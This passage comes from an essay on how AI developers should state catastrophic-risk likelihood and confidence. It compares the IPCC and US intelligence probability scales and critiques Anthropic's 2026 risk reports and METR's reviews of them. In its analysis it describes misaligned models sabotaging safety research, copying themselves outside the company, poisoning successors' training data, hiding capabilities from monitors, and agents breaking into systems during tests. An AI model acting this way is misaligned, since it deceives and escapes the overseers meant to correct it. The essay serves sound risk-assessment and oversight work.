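| The probability of an event | Likelihood, if confidence is high | A 2% chance of a power cut within twelve months |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, if confidence is high | The distribution of possible damage |

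A developer that followed the last two rows strictly would rarely state the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, because its confidence would seldom be high. That would keep weak estimates out of the disclosure, but readers wouldn't learn how likely the developer thinks a catastrophe is when it decides to release the model. For a decision like that, it is better to give the likelihood and say that confidence in it is low.

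Several of the IPCC's smaller rules suit AI well. Authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. They should reserve low-confidence findings for matters of major concern, which include AI catastrophes, and explain why they include them. They should also judge a cause and its effect separately. A developer might have little idea whether criminals will get into an electricity distributor's control system but be fairly sure that the power would go off if they did. Putting both judgements into one sentence would hide the better-supported one.

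### The American intelligence scale

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), includes rules on how US intelligence analysts express confidence. National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 report on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction among those that used confidence terms without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to review whether their reports properly expressed uncertainty, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

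The directive also has seven steps, but the ranges differ from the IPCC's.

| Directive 203 | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1%–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0%–1% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5%–20% | Very unlikely | 0%–10% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20%–45% | Unlikely | 0%–33% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45%–55% | About as likely as not | 33%–66% |
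| Likely, or probable | 55%–80% | Likely | 66%–100% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80%–95% | Very likely | 90%–100% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95%–99% | Virtually certain | 99%–100% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 2% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Under the directive, the same outcome has "almost no chance", and "unlikely" starts at 20%. A developer that writes "unlikely" without a range leaves readers to guess which scale it uses, if any.

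Both scales, like EFSA's, are too coarse for rare catastrophes because neither distinguishes between probabilities below 1%. A developer would need to add its own steps, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100".

Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread because "high" and "unlikely" seem to contradict each other. Two sentences are clearer: "An attack is unlikely (20%–45%). We have high confidence in this judgement because three independent teams reached it." Under the same rule, an analyst would also split "unlikely, with low confidence" into two sentences.

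The directive also tells analysts to explain why they are uncertain, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations, and say whether a judgement has changed since their last report. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would change the judgement. They should not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

Analysts don't always follow these rules. A writer for The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. Managers have also disagreed about using numbers. According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in two of its main series of reports in 1976. By 2015, according to Friedman and colleagues, it was telling analysts that it did not condone percentages for likelihood. An AI company that adopts a scale should therefore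 check a sample of its reports to see whether staff use it.

### Rewriting "the risk of serious misuse is low"

That invented sentence is almost useless to a reader because it doesn't identify the misuse, the victims or the period, and it gives no range for "low". Suppose the developer was thinking of the power cut from earlier examples but hasn't done the work needed for the 0.5% to 8% range. The table builds a full description one part at a time, again with invented details. Several parts resemble the duties American agencies had when an impact statement was missing information.

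| Part | Text | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | "A criminal group of moderate skill could use our model, within twelve months of its release, to break into the control systems of a regional electricity distributor and cut off the power for more than a day." | See which harms the judgement covers, and ask about the ones it leaves out |
| Who is harmed, and how badly | "About 300,000 people would lose power. A few who depend on electrical medical equipment could die. Damage would probably run to tens of millions of euros." | Compare the harm with other risks and with legal definitions of catastrophe |
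| Whether the harm is reversible | "Engineers could restore the power within three days if the attackers damaged only software. If they destroyed a large transformer, replacing it could take more than a year." | Plan for both cases, for example by storing fuel or a spare transformer |
| Evidence on each side | "Hackers cut off power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and our model solves 70% of a set of hacking exercises. But in our tests it rarely exploited control software without expert help." | Weigh the evidence independently, or add to it |
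| Likelihood and its meaning | "There is a small chance that this will happen within the twelve months. By that we mean less than 10%, the highest figure that either of our two outside specialists would accept." | Compare the chance with a limit or with the price of a safeguard |
| Confidence | "Our confidence in that judgement is low. It rests on one team's tests and on two specialists who disagree about whether criminals would find such an attack worthwhile." | Decide how far to rely on it, and ask for a second team |
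| What is unknown | "We do not know how many groups would try, or whether the model showed its full ability in our tests." | Choose what to research next |
| Why there is no closer number | "The answer depends mainly on the number of attempts, and we have found no records of them." | Challenge the reason, for example by producing records |
| What the developer tried | "We asked two insurers and a national cybersecurity agency for records. We also invited twelve specialists to make a structured estimate, but only two agreed." | Judge whether the effort was proportionate to the harm |
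| What would change the judgement | "We would raise our estimate if the model exploited control software unaided in any test, or if police found a criminal group preparing such an attack. We would lower it if an independent team tried for three months and failed." | Check later whether the developer did what it promised |

The full description is about 300 words, so a developer can't write one for every conceivable misuse. The developer can group minor harms and write full descriptions only for harms that affect a decision.

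The phrase "less than 10%" makes one part of the description semi-quantitative. Adding it takes the developer little effort and helps readers see when words aren't enough. The earlier €1 million safeguard against the power cut was worth buying if the chance of an attack was above about 3.5%. That figure lies inside the range, so a reader can see that the developer needs a closer estimate before it turns the safeguard down, which they couldn't have seen from the word "low".

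If the developer can't defend even "less than 10%", it should drop the likelihood term and write that the harm is possible. Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate, and to use it without "just" or "distinctly" in front. He warned that readers stop noticing the word when a report is full of trivial possibilities. The developer can then use the IPCC's ratings: "It is possible that the model would sabotage our systems. The evidence is limited, and specialists disagree about what it shows."

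The table puts severity before likelihood because the severity of a harm affects how people interpret likelihood terms, according to evidence cited by Mastrandrea and colleagues. They also advise authors to consider stating both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. Here the developer could add that the chance of no such attack is above 90%.

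The text also uses "we" throughout. Kent complained that analysts hid behind words such as "apparently" and "suggests", which leave readers unsure who is making the judgement. "Concerns exist about misuse" has the same fault. If the company's safety team and its executives disagree, the description should identify who holds each view.

A regulator may still insist on a number that the developer doesn't believe in. Kent's colleagues sometimes answered such requests with figures that they called planning assumptions, not estimates. They printed a red warning across one set of speculative tables in case someone separated them from the text. A developer can put the main assumption in the same sentence as the number, because people will quote the number without the surrounding text.

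### Mistakes that make a description misleading

The easiest mistake is to use a label without defining it. "Medium risk" might refer to what the model can do, how much harm it could cause or how urgently staff should respond. A written definition may still be unclear if it relies on words such as "meaningful" or "significant". The developer can check a definition by giving two employees the same test results and asking each to choose a label independently. If they often disagree, outsiders probably can't tell what the label means either.

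Leaving out severity is just as misleading. A 1% chance of ten deaths and a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths both count as "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but the expected number of deaths is 0.1 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. A drafter who can't estimate the number of victims can still say whether the harm would affect a household, a city or a country, and whether it could spread.

The third mistake is to treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety. "Our tests found no sign that the model can help with a biological weapon" means little unless readers know how likely the tests were to detect that ability if the model had it. Suppose that before testing, specialists saw a 20% chance that it did. If the tests would detect the ability only half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. If they would detect it 95% of the time, the chance falls to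 about 1%.

Developers will rarely know exactly how often their search would find an ability that a model has, but they can describe the search and test it on a model known to have a similar ability. It would be better to write, "Five specialists spent three weeks trying to get this help from the model and failed. The same team had found a comparable ability in only two of four earlier models that had it, so we do not treat this result as strong evidence of safety."

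## How to judge a published disclosure

People outside a company usually can't repeat its tests, but they can use five questions to check how it got from its evidence to the wording of its disclosure.

| Question | How to check |
|---|---|
| Does the developer define its labels? | Look for a range or a rule beside each label, and for the harm, period and baseline it refers to |
| Does the evidence support the label? | Split the main argument into steps, try numbers for each and see what they imply together |
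| Does the developer keep likelihood and confidence apart? | When a rating changes, ask whether the danger changed or only the evidence |
| Does it explain why it gives no number? | Look for a reason specific to this harm, and for a published method it could have used |
| Could anyone show the claim to be wrong? | Look for an observation that would change the rating, and check whether it has already happened |

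Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026 make a good test, because the company rates each threat and then argues for the rating at length.

### Anthropic's ratings

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. It covers four threats. The first is sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. The second is automated research, which could speed up technology so much that it upsets the balance of power within and between nations. The third is individuals or small groups making existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the fourth is better-resourced teams making novel ones.

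| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, which the August edition calls misalignment in high-stakes settings | "Very low but not negligible" | Low |
| Automated research and development | "Very low" | Low |
| Existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Higher than in February, but not above low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | No reported rise |

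The August column mostly follows a commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentary describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", although the February table has "very low". Anthropic may have changed the rating in a document published between February and August. A reviewer who wants to know whether a risk has risen should compare the original tables rather than summaries.

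### Whether the labels have a meaning

In its February introduction, Anthropic gives no range for "low" or "very low" and doesn't use the terms consistently. The summary table rates three of the four threats "very low", but the sentence after the table calls the risk from each of them "low".

The company also says it assesses both its marginal risk and the absolute risk if the whole industry had similar models and practices. The table has only one label for each threat and doesn't show which of these risks the label describes.

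Severity is a little clearer. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses statutory definitions like California's in separate documents. For sabotage, it prioritises cases that could cause a "very large increase" in the chance of a global catastrophe, and a footnote gives 50% or more as an example. But this is a proportional increase, and Anthropic doesn't state the baseline. A 50% increase adds 0.1 percentage points if the baseline is 0.2%, but 5 points if it is 10%.

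In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi goes through the August edition's definitions one by one and mostly praises them. They distinguish several kinds of misalignment, such as "pervasive" misalignment, which shows up over a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which shows up only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. The definitions he lists do not include one for "low".

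The definition of the threat also changed between the two editions. In February, sabotage included harm that a model caused inadvertently, and Anthropic mentioned "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. According to thezvi, the August scenario leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. He objects that much of the trouble at OpenAI before its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July was incidental harm of this kind. Because the rating went up even though the definition became narrower, a reader who compares only the two labels may underestimate the change.

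A label without a range can also hide a trend. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for previous models. It still used "very low" for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. If "very low" covers 0.01% to 1%, the risk could have risen a hundredfold in those eight months without leaving the category.

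The Responsible Scaling Policy requires an overall assessment of each risk but not a numerical probability, so Anthropic did not break its own policy by describing risks in words. The policy also does not guarantee that an outsider will check those descriptions. As thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have asked for an external review of the August report, but thezvi says it did not.

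### How the August argument works

In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misalignment is structured as a calculation. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains it step by step. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, minus the harm that its safeguards would prevent.

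It splits this total into three parts. The first is harm through eight listed pathways, such as a model copying itself outside the company or poisoning its successors' training data. The second is harm through any other pathway. The third is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI deliberately engineered.

For the eight pathways, the company distinguishes three kinds of misalignment. It treats the risk from each kind as the product of three factors, and it rates each factor in words.

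| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if it exists | Would Anthropic mitigate the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, in examples already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | One rating for this and the next column: expected harm is low | See previous column | Likely |

This layout lets a critic dispute one cell without rejecting the rest. For instance, thezvi disagrees with "somewhat likely" in the second row. He thinks the company would probably fail to mitigate pervasive misalignment that is still unknown, because it has already escaped the company's checks.

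But verbal ratings can't be multiplied, and the gap in the second row matters. Suppose known misalignment is certain to exist and would do 10 units of harm, a fifth of which remains after safeguards. Its expected harm is 2 units. Suppose also that unknown pervasive misalignment has a 2% chance of existing, and that 40% of its harm remains after safeguards. Its expected harm is 0.8 units if it would do 100 units of harm without safeguards, but 80 units if it would do 10,000. "Very unlikely" therefore doesn't show that the second row is the smaller risk.

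A disclosure's overall risk rating can't be lower than its rating for any one part. Anthropic concludes that the risk through the eight pathways is very low, but it claims only that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". As thezvi points out, this claim alone means the overall rating must be at least "low".

### Testing the words with numbers

One part of the argument concerns harm that starts inside the company and could still be reversed. Anthropic's heading for it claims that such harm, apart from harm through widespread deliberate underperformance, "is likely to be mitigated". The LessWrong post paraphrases the support for this as four steps:

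- a model that takes harmful actions will probably try more than once
- many of those attempts will probably happen where the company monitors its models
- the company will then probably detect at least one
- having detected one, it will probably mitigate the harm.

Each step depends on the one before, so the chance that all four hold is the product of their probabilities. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means at least 66%.

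| Chance of each step | Chance that all four hold |
|---|---|
| 66% | 19% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% |

If four steps each only just count as "likely" on the IPCC's scale (66%), the conclusion that depends on all of them is about 19% probable, which the IPCC would call "unlikely". For the conclusion to be "likely", each step has to be about 90% probable, which the IPCC calls "very likely". Anthropic hasn't adopted the IPCC's scale and may well believe that each step is 95% probable, which would make the conclusion about 81% probable. But readers can't tell from the wording whether the safeguard is weak, at 19%, or fairly good, at 81%.

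Harm may also be avoided even if the chain breaks. A harmful attempt might fail on its own, or an employee might happen to notice it. If half of the cases in which the chain breaks still end without harm, the chance of avoiding harm is about 60%, not 19%. A reviewer should therefore treat the product as the strength of this argument, not as the chance that the company avoids harm.

The third step also depends on an unstated assumption that detection is at least partly independent across attempts. If a monitor has a 30% chance of catching any one attempt, it has an 83% chance of catching at least one of five independent attempts. If it reacts to all five in the same way, the chance stays at 30%. To support "likely", Anthropic would need to show both the average detection rate and how much the results vary between attempts.

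Another part of the argument instead draws a stronger claim from weaker ones. Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for its view that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each suggest that it is "unlikely". Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely", as does a review of how the company trained these models.

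Several pieces of moderate evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a disclosure gives four lines of evidence about a harm, two rated "unlikely" (20%) and two "somewhat unlikely" (35%), where each figure is what someone who started at 50% would believe after seeing only that line. If the lines are independent, their odds of 0.25, 0.25, 0.54 and 0.54 multiply to 0.018, a probability of about 1.8%. If they rest on the same evidence, the answer is closer to the 20% from the strongest line alone.

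The LessWrong post calls Anthropic's first claim the most important in the argument. This claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight the company relies on. Many of the later claims take the form "we looked and found nothing", which means little if a model could hide what the company was looking for. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that several claims would fail if the first one did.

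Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first claim is false, and that in this case the four lines of evidence are worthless and the probability goes back to 50%. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.6%. Three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that the first claim is wrong, so a reviewer with limited time should start with the evidence on covert capabilities. The 50% starting point is pessimistic, but a lower one would lead to the same advice. The evidence on covert capabilities comes from tests, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

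### Why one rating rose

By Anthropic's account, its arguments in August still pointed to a very low risk through the eight pathways, but it chose the higher rating of "low" out of caution. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it kept the "low" rating and attributed it to "increased uncertainty" after the incident disclosures.

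Raising the rating was reasonable. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if the company's arguments are sound and 5% if they aren't. Someone who is 95% sure the arguments are sound should put the overall chance at about 0.35%. If the incidents lower that confidence to 80%, the overall chance rises to about 1.1%, about three times as high, even though the arguments haven't changed.

Readers who see only "low" can't tell whether the models became more dangerous or the company became less sure. Anthropic handled this better in February, when it rated novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August it could have written: "We still think that misalignment is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Our confidence in that judgement has fallen from high to medium, because models in cybersecurity tests behaved in ways we had not expected."

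### Whether Anthropic explains the missing numbers

Anthropic's February introduction gives no general reason for rating the risks in words. It comes close to giving one only for novel weapons, where it calls the threat "inherently uncertain". That phrase describes the problem, but a reviewer would still want to know what the company had tried and which missing fact prevented it from giving even a numerical range.

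The August argument makes the omission more noticeable, because a company that has written its risk as a sum of products has already done much of the preparation for an estimate. There is still a fair case for not giving one. Nobody has the records needed to estimate how often training produces hidden misalignment, and thezvi describes the breakdown as an accounting identity that would be useful if someone could measure its terms. SaferAI has hardly tested its own method on loss of control.

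Some of the factors are much easier to measure than others. An appendix to the August report covers evaluations of the company's automated monitoring, so the company should be able to give a detection rate with a range. It could also measure the share of internal use that monitoring covers. It could publish figures for these factors, describe the chance that hidden misalignment exists in words, and state that this description has much weaker support than the figures. Readers could then see how much of "likely to be mitigated" came from data.

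The missing numbers matter because the ratings support a decision. In February, Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test", since they keep the company in a position to do beneficial work. Such a test has a break-even point, even if it is unstated. A reviewer could ask Anthropic how likely a catastrophe would have to be for its activities to fail the test, and whether it would still call a risk of that size "low".

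### Looking for observations that would change a rating

Anthropic's February report makes a claim that people can check without waiting for a catastrophe. The company wrote that serious sabotage would be very unlikely if people closely reviewed everything a model did, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight. The second judgment also depends on the models' goals and on monitoring.

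A reader can track which of those descriptions fits the company better. Anthropic said in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026). This doesn't show how closely people reviewed the code, so a reviewer could ask what share of the changes a person read before the company used them.

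Anthropic's February rating for existing kinds of weapons rested partly on a mistake. The company listed real-time classifiers, which block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry, among its main safeguards, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they were off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August and revised its February judgement for the worse.

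Suppose a filter stops 95% of the dangerous requests it checks. If it runs on every conversation, 5% get through. If it runs on only 90% of conversations, 14.5% get through, nearly three times as many. Contractors may be less likely than the public to ask for help with a weapon, so Anthropic's gap in coverage could have added little risk. But "very low but not negligible" had no range, so outsiders can't work out how wrong the original rating was. A reviewer should ask what share of use any safeguard covers and when someone last checked that it was on.

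The break-ins during cybersecurity tests are relevant to the claim that the company would probably detect harmful actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the first three only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and the fourth only because staff were assembling transcripts for METR. The four-step argument is about ordinary internal use, which has its own monitoring, but the break-ins still count against a general assumption that the company notices harmful actions promptly.

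A developer can also make its claims harder to refute by changing what would count against them. Between February and August, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. According to thezvi, the new threshold for novel weapons considers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and he worries about other routes to the same harm. New evidence can justify a revision, and the August report describes both changes near the beginning, so readers can at least compare the versions. A reviewer should work out whether the current models would have crossed the old thresholds.

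### METR's reviews

METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe was very low because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from being able to automate research in any important field. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report didn't contain enough evidence to establish this.

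Much of the evidence came from a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and its earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative.

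In a small survey, one answer can matter. Suppose 15 of 16 employees say a model can't replace a researcher and one leaves the question blank. Reporting "0 of 16" gives a 95% upper bound of about 17% for the share of all staff who think it can. Leaving out the blank answer gives "0 of 15" and a bound of 18%, which is hardly different. But if the missing person would have said the model can replace a researcher, the result is 1 of 16 and the bound is 26%. The company could also no longer say its staff were unanimous, which is probably what readers would remember.

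METR also objected that the argument considered only full automation. A model that can't replace researchers might still speed up their work enough to contribute to the threat. The error is in the scenario, so a better survey of the same question would not have fixed it.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field. Anthropic could not have used that evidence when it decided to release the model. A reviewer should therefore judge the conclusion separately from the argument the developer had at the time.

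Anthropic responded by planning changes to the public report, and METR assessed them in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR published both reviews and recommended that people read the original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Without it, readers would have seen only the corrected report and a milder review.

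METR published two reviews of the August report, on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

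Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

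Those two findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But they show why "low" isn't a sufficient summary. According to Benzinga, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. The available measures also gave different impressions of Model 2's lead. It was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A developer that quoted only the index would make the model seem less concerning than one that quoted only the test.

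The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment section. The review raised at least one serious concern, that the company's training might have affected the tests it uses to judge alignment. This kind of review can find gaps in an argument, but the reviewer, like SaferAI's simulated experts, may share the faults of the models being assessed.

### Statements by other developers

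Other large developers have tended to publish findings about a model's capabilities but not an overall rating of the risk from the company's activities. Four examples from 2025 do well on some of the five questions and badly on others. All four companies have released newer models since.

OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. In the system card, it defined that level as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it. The disclosure clearly separates the precaution from the evidence. Readers learn that OpenAI was unsure and chose the more cautious category, but not how likely it thought an attack was.

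Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of its critical capability levels, but had reached the alert threshold for one of them, which concerns help with cyberattacks. It added that models might reach that level in the foreseeable future. Readers can learn from the alert which way the risk is moving, which they couldn't learn from "not reached" alone. Google DeepMind could have made the forecast checkable by giving a date or a range of dates.

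Meta's model card for Llama 4 describes threat modelling and tests of whether the models could automate attacks. Meta concludes that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes", but gives no confidence level or scores alongside this claim, so readers have to take it on trust. This is a serious weakness for models whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't withdraw them if it was wrong.

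xAI went furthest towards numbers. Its risk management framework of August 2025 set a limit on dishonesty: a model had to lie in fewer than half of the cases in a benchmark called MASK, which puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe. Grok 4's model card reported a rate of 43%, which met the limit. Anyone can check that comparison in seconds. But the limit measures behaviour in a test, and xAI did not estimate how much harm a model that lied 49% of the time might do. OpenAI's few careful words about biology are more informative about risk than this percentage.

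### Scores for the underlying frameworks

A "low" rating also leaves open whether the risk is low enough, which depends on the limits in a company's framework. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, meaning how much risk the company will accept. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best existing practice on each criterion.

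These percentages measure how closely a document matches a checklist, so a company that scores 35% isn't necessarily four times as safe as one that scores 8%. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. SaferAI has long argued for numerical risk tolerances, and someone who shares Koessler and colleagues' doubts about basing decisions on risk estimates might give that item less weight. But a reviewer can use the result on risk tolerance without accepting SaferAI's weighting. If a framework sets no limit on acceptable risk, the reviewer can ask the company to name the rating at which it would have held the model back.

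The scores predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy and both of the company's risk reports. They also cover what companies promise in their frameworks, not whether the companies keep those promises or argue well in a particular disclosure. METR, for example, had to read the evidence behind a single rating to find the miscounted survey answer.
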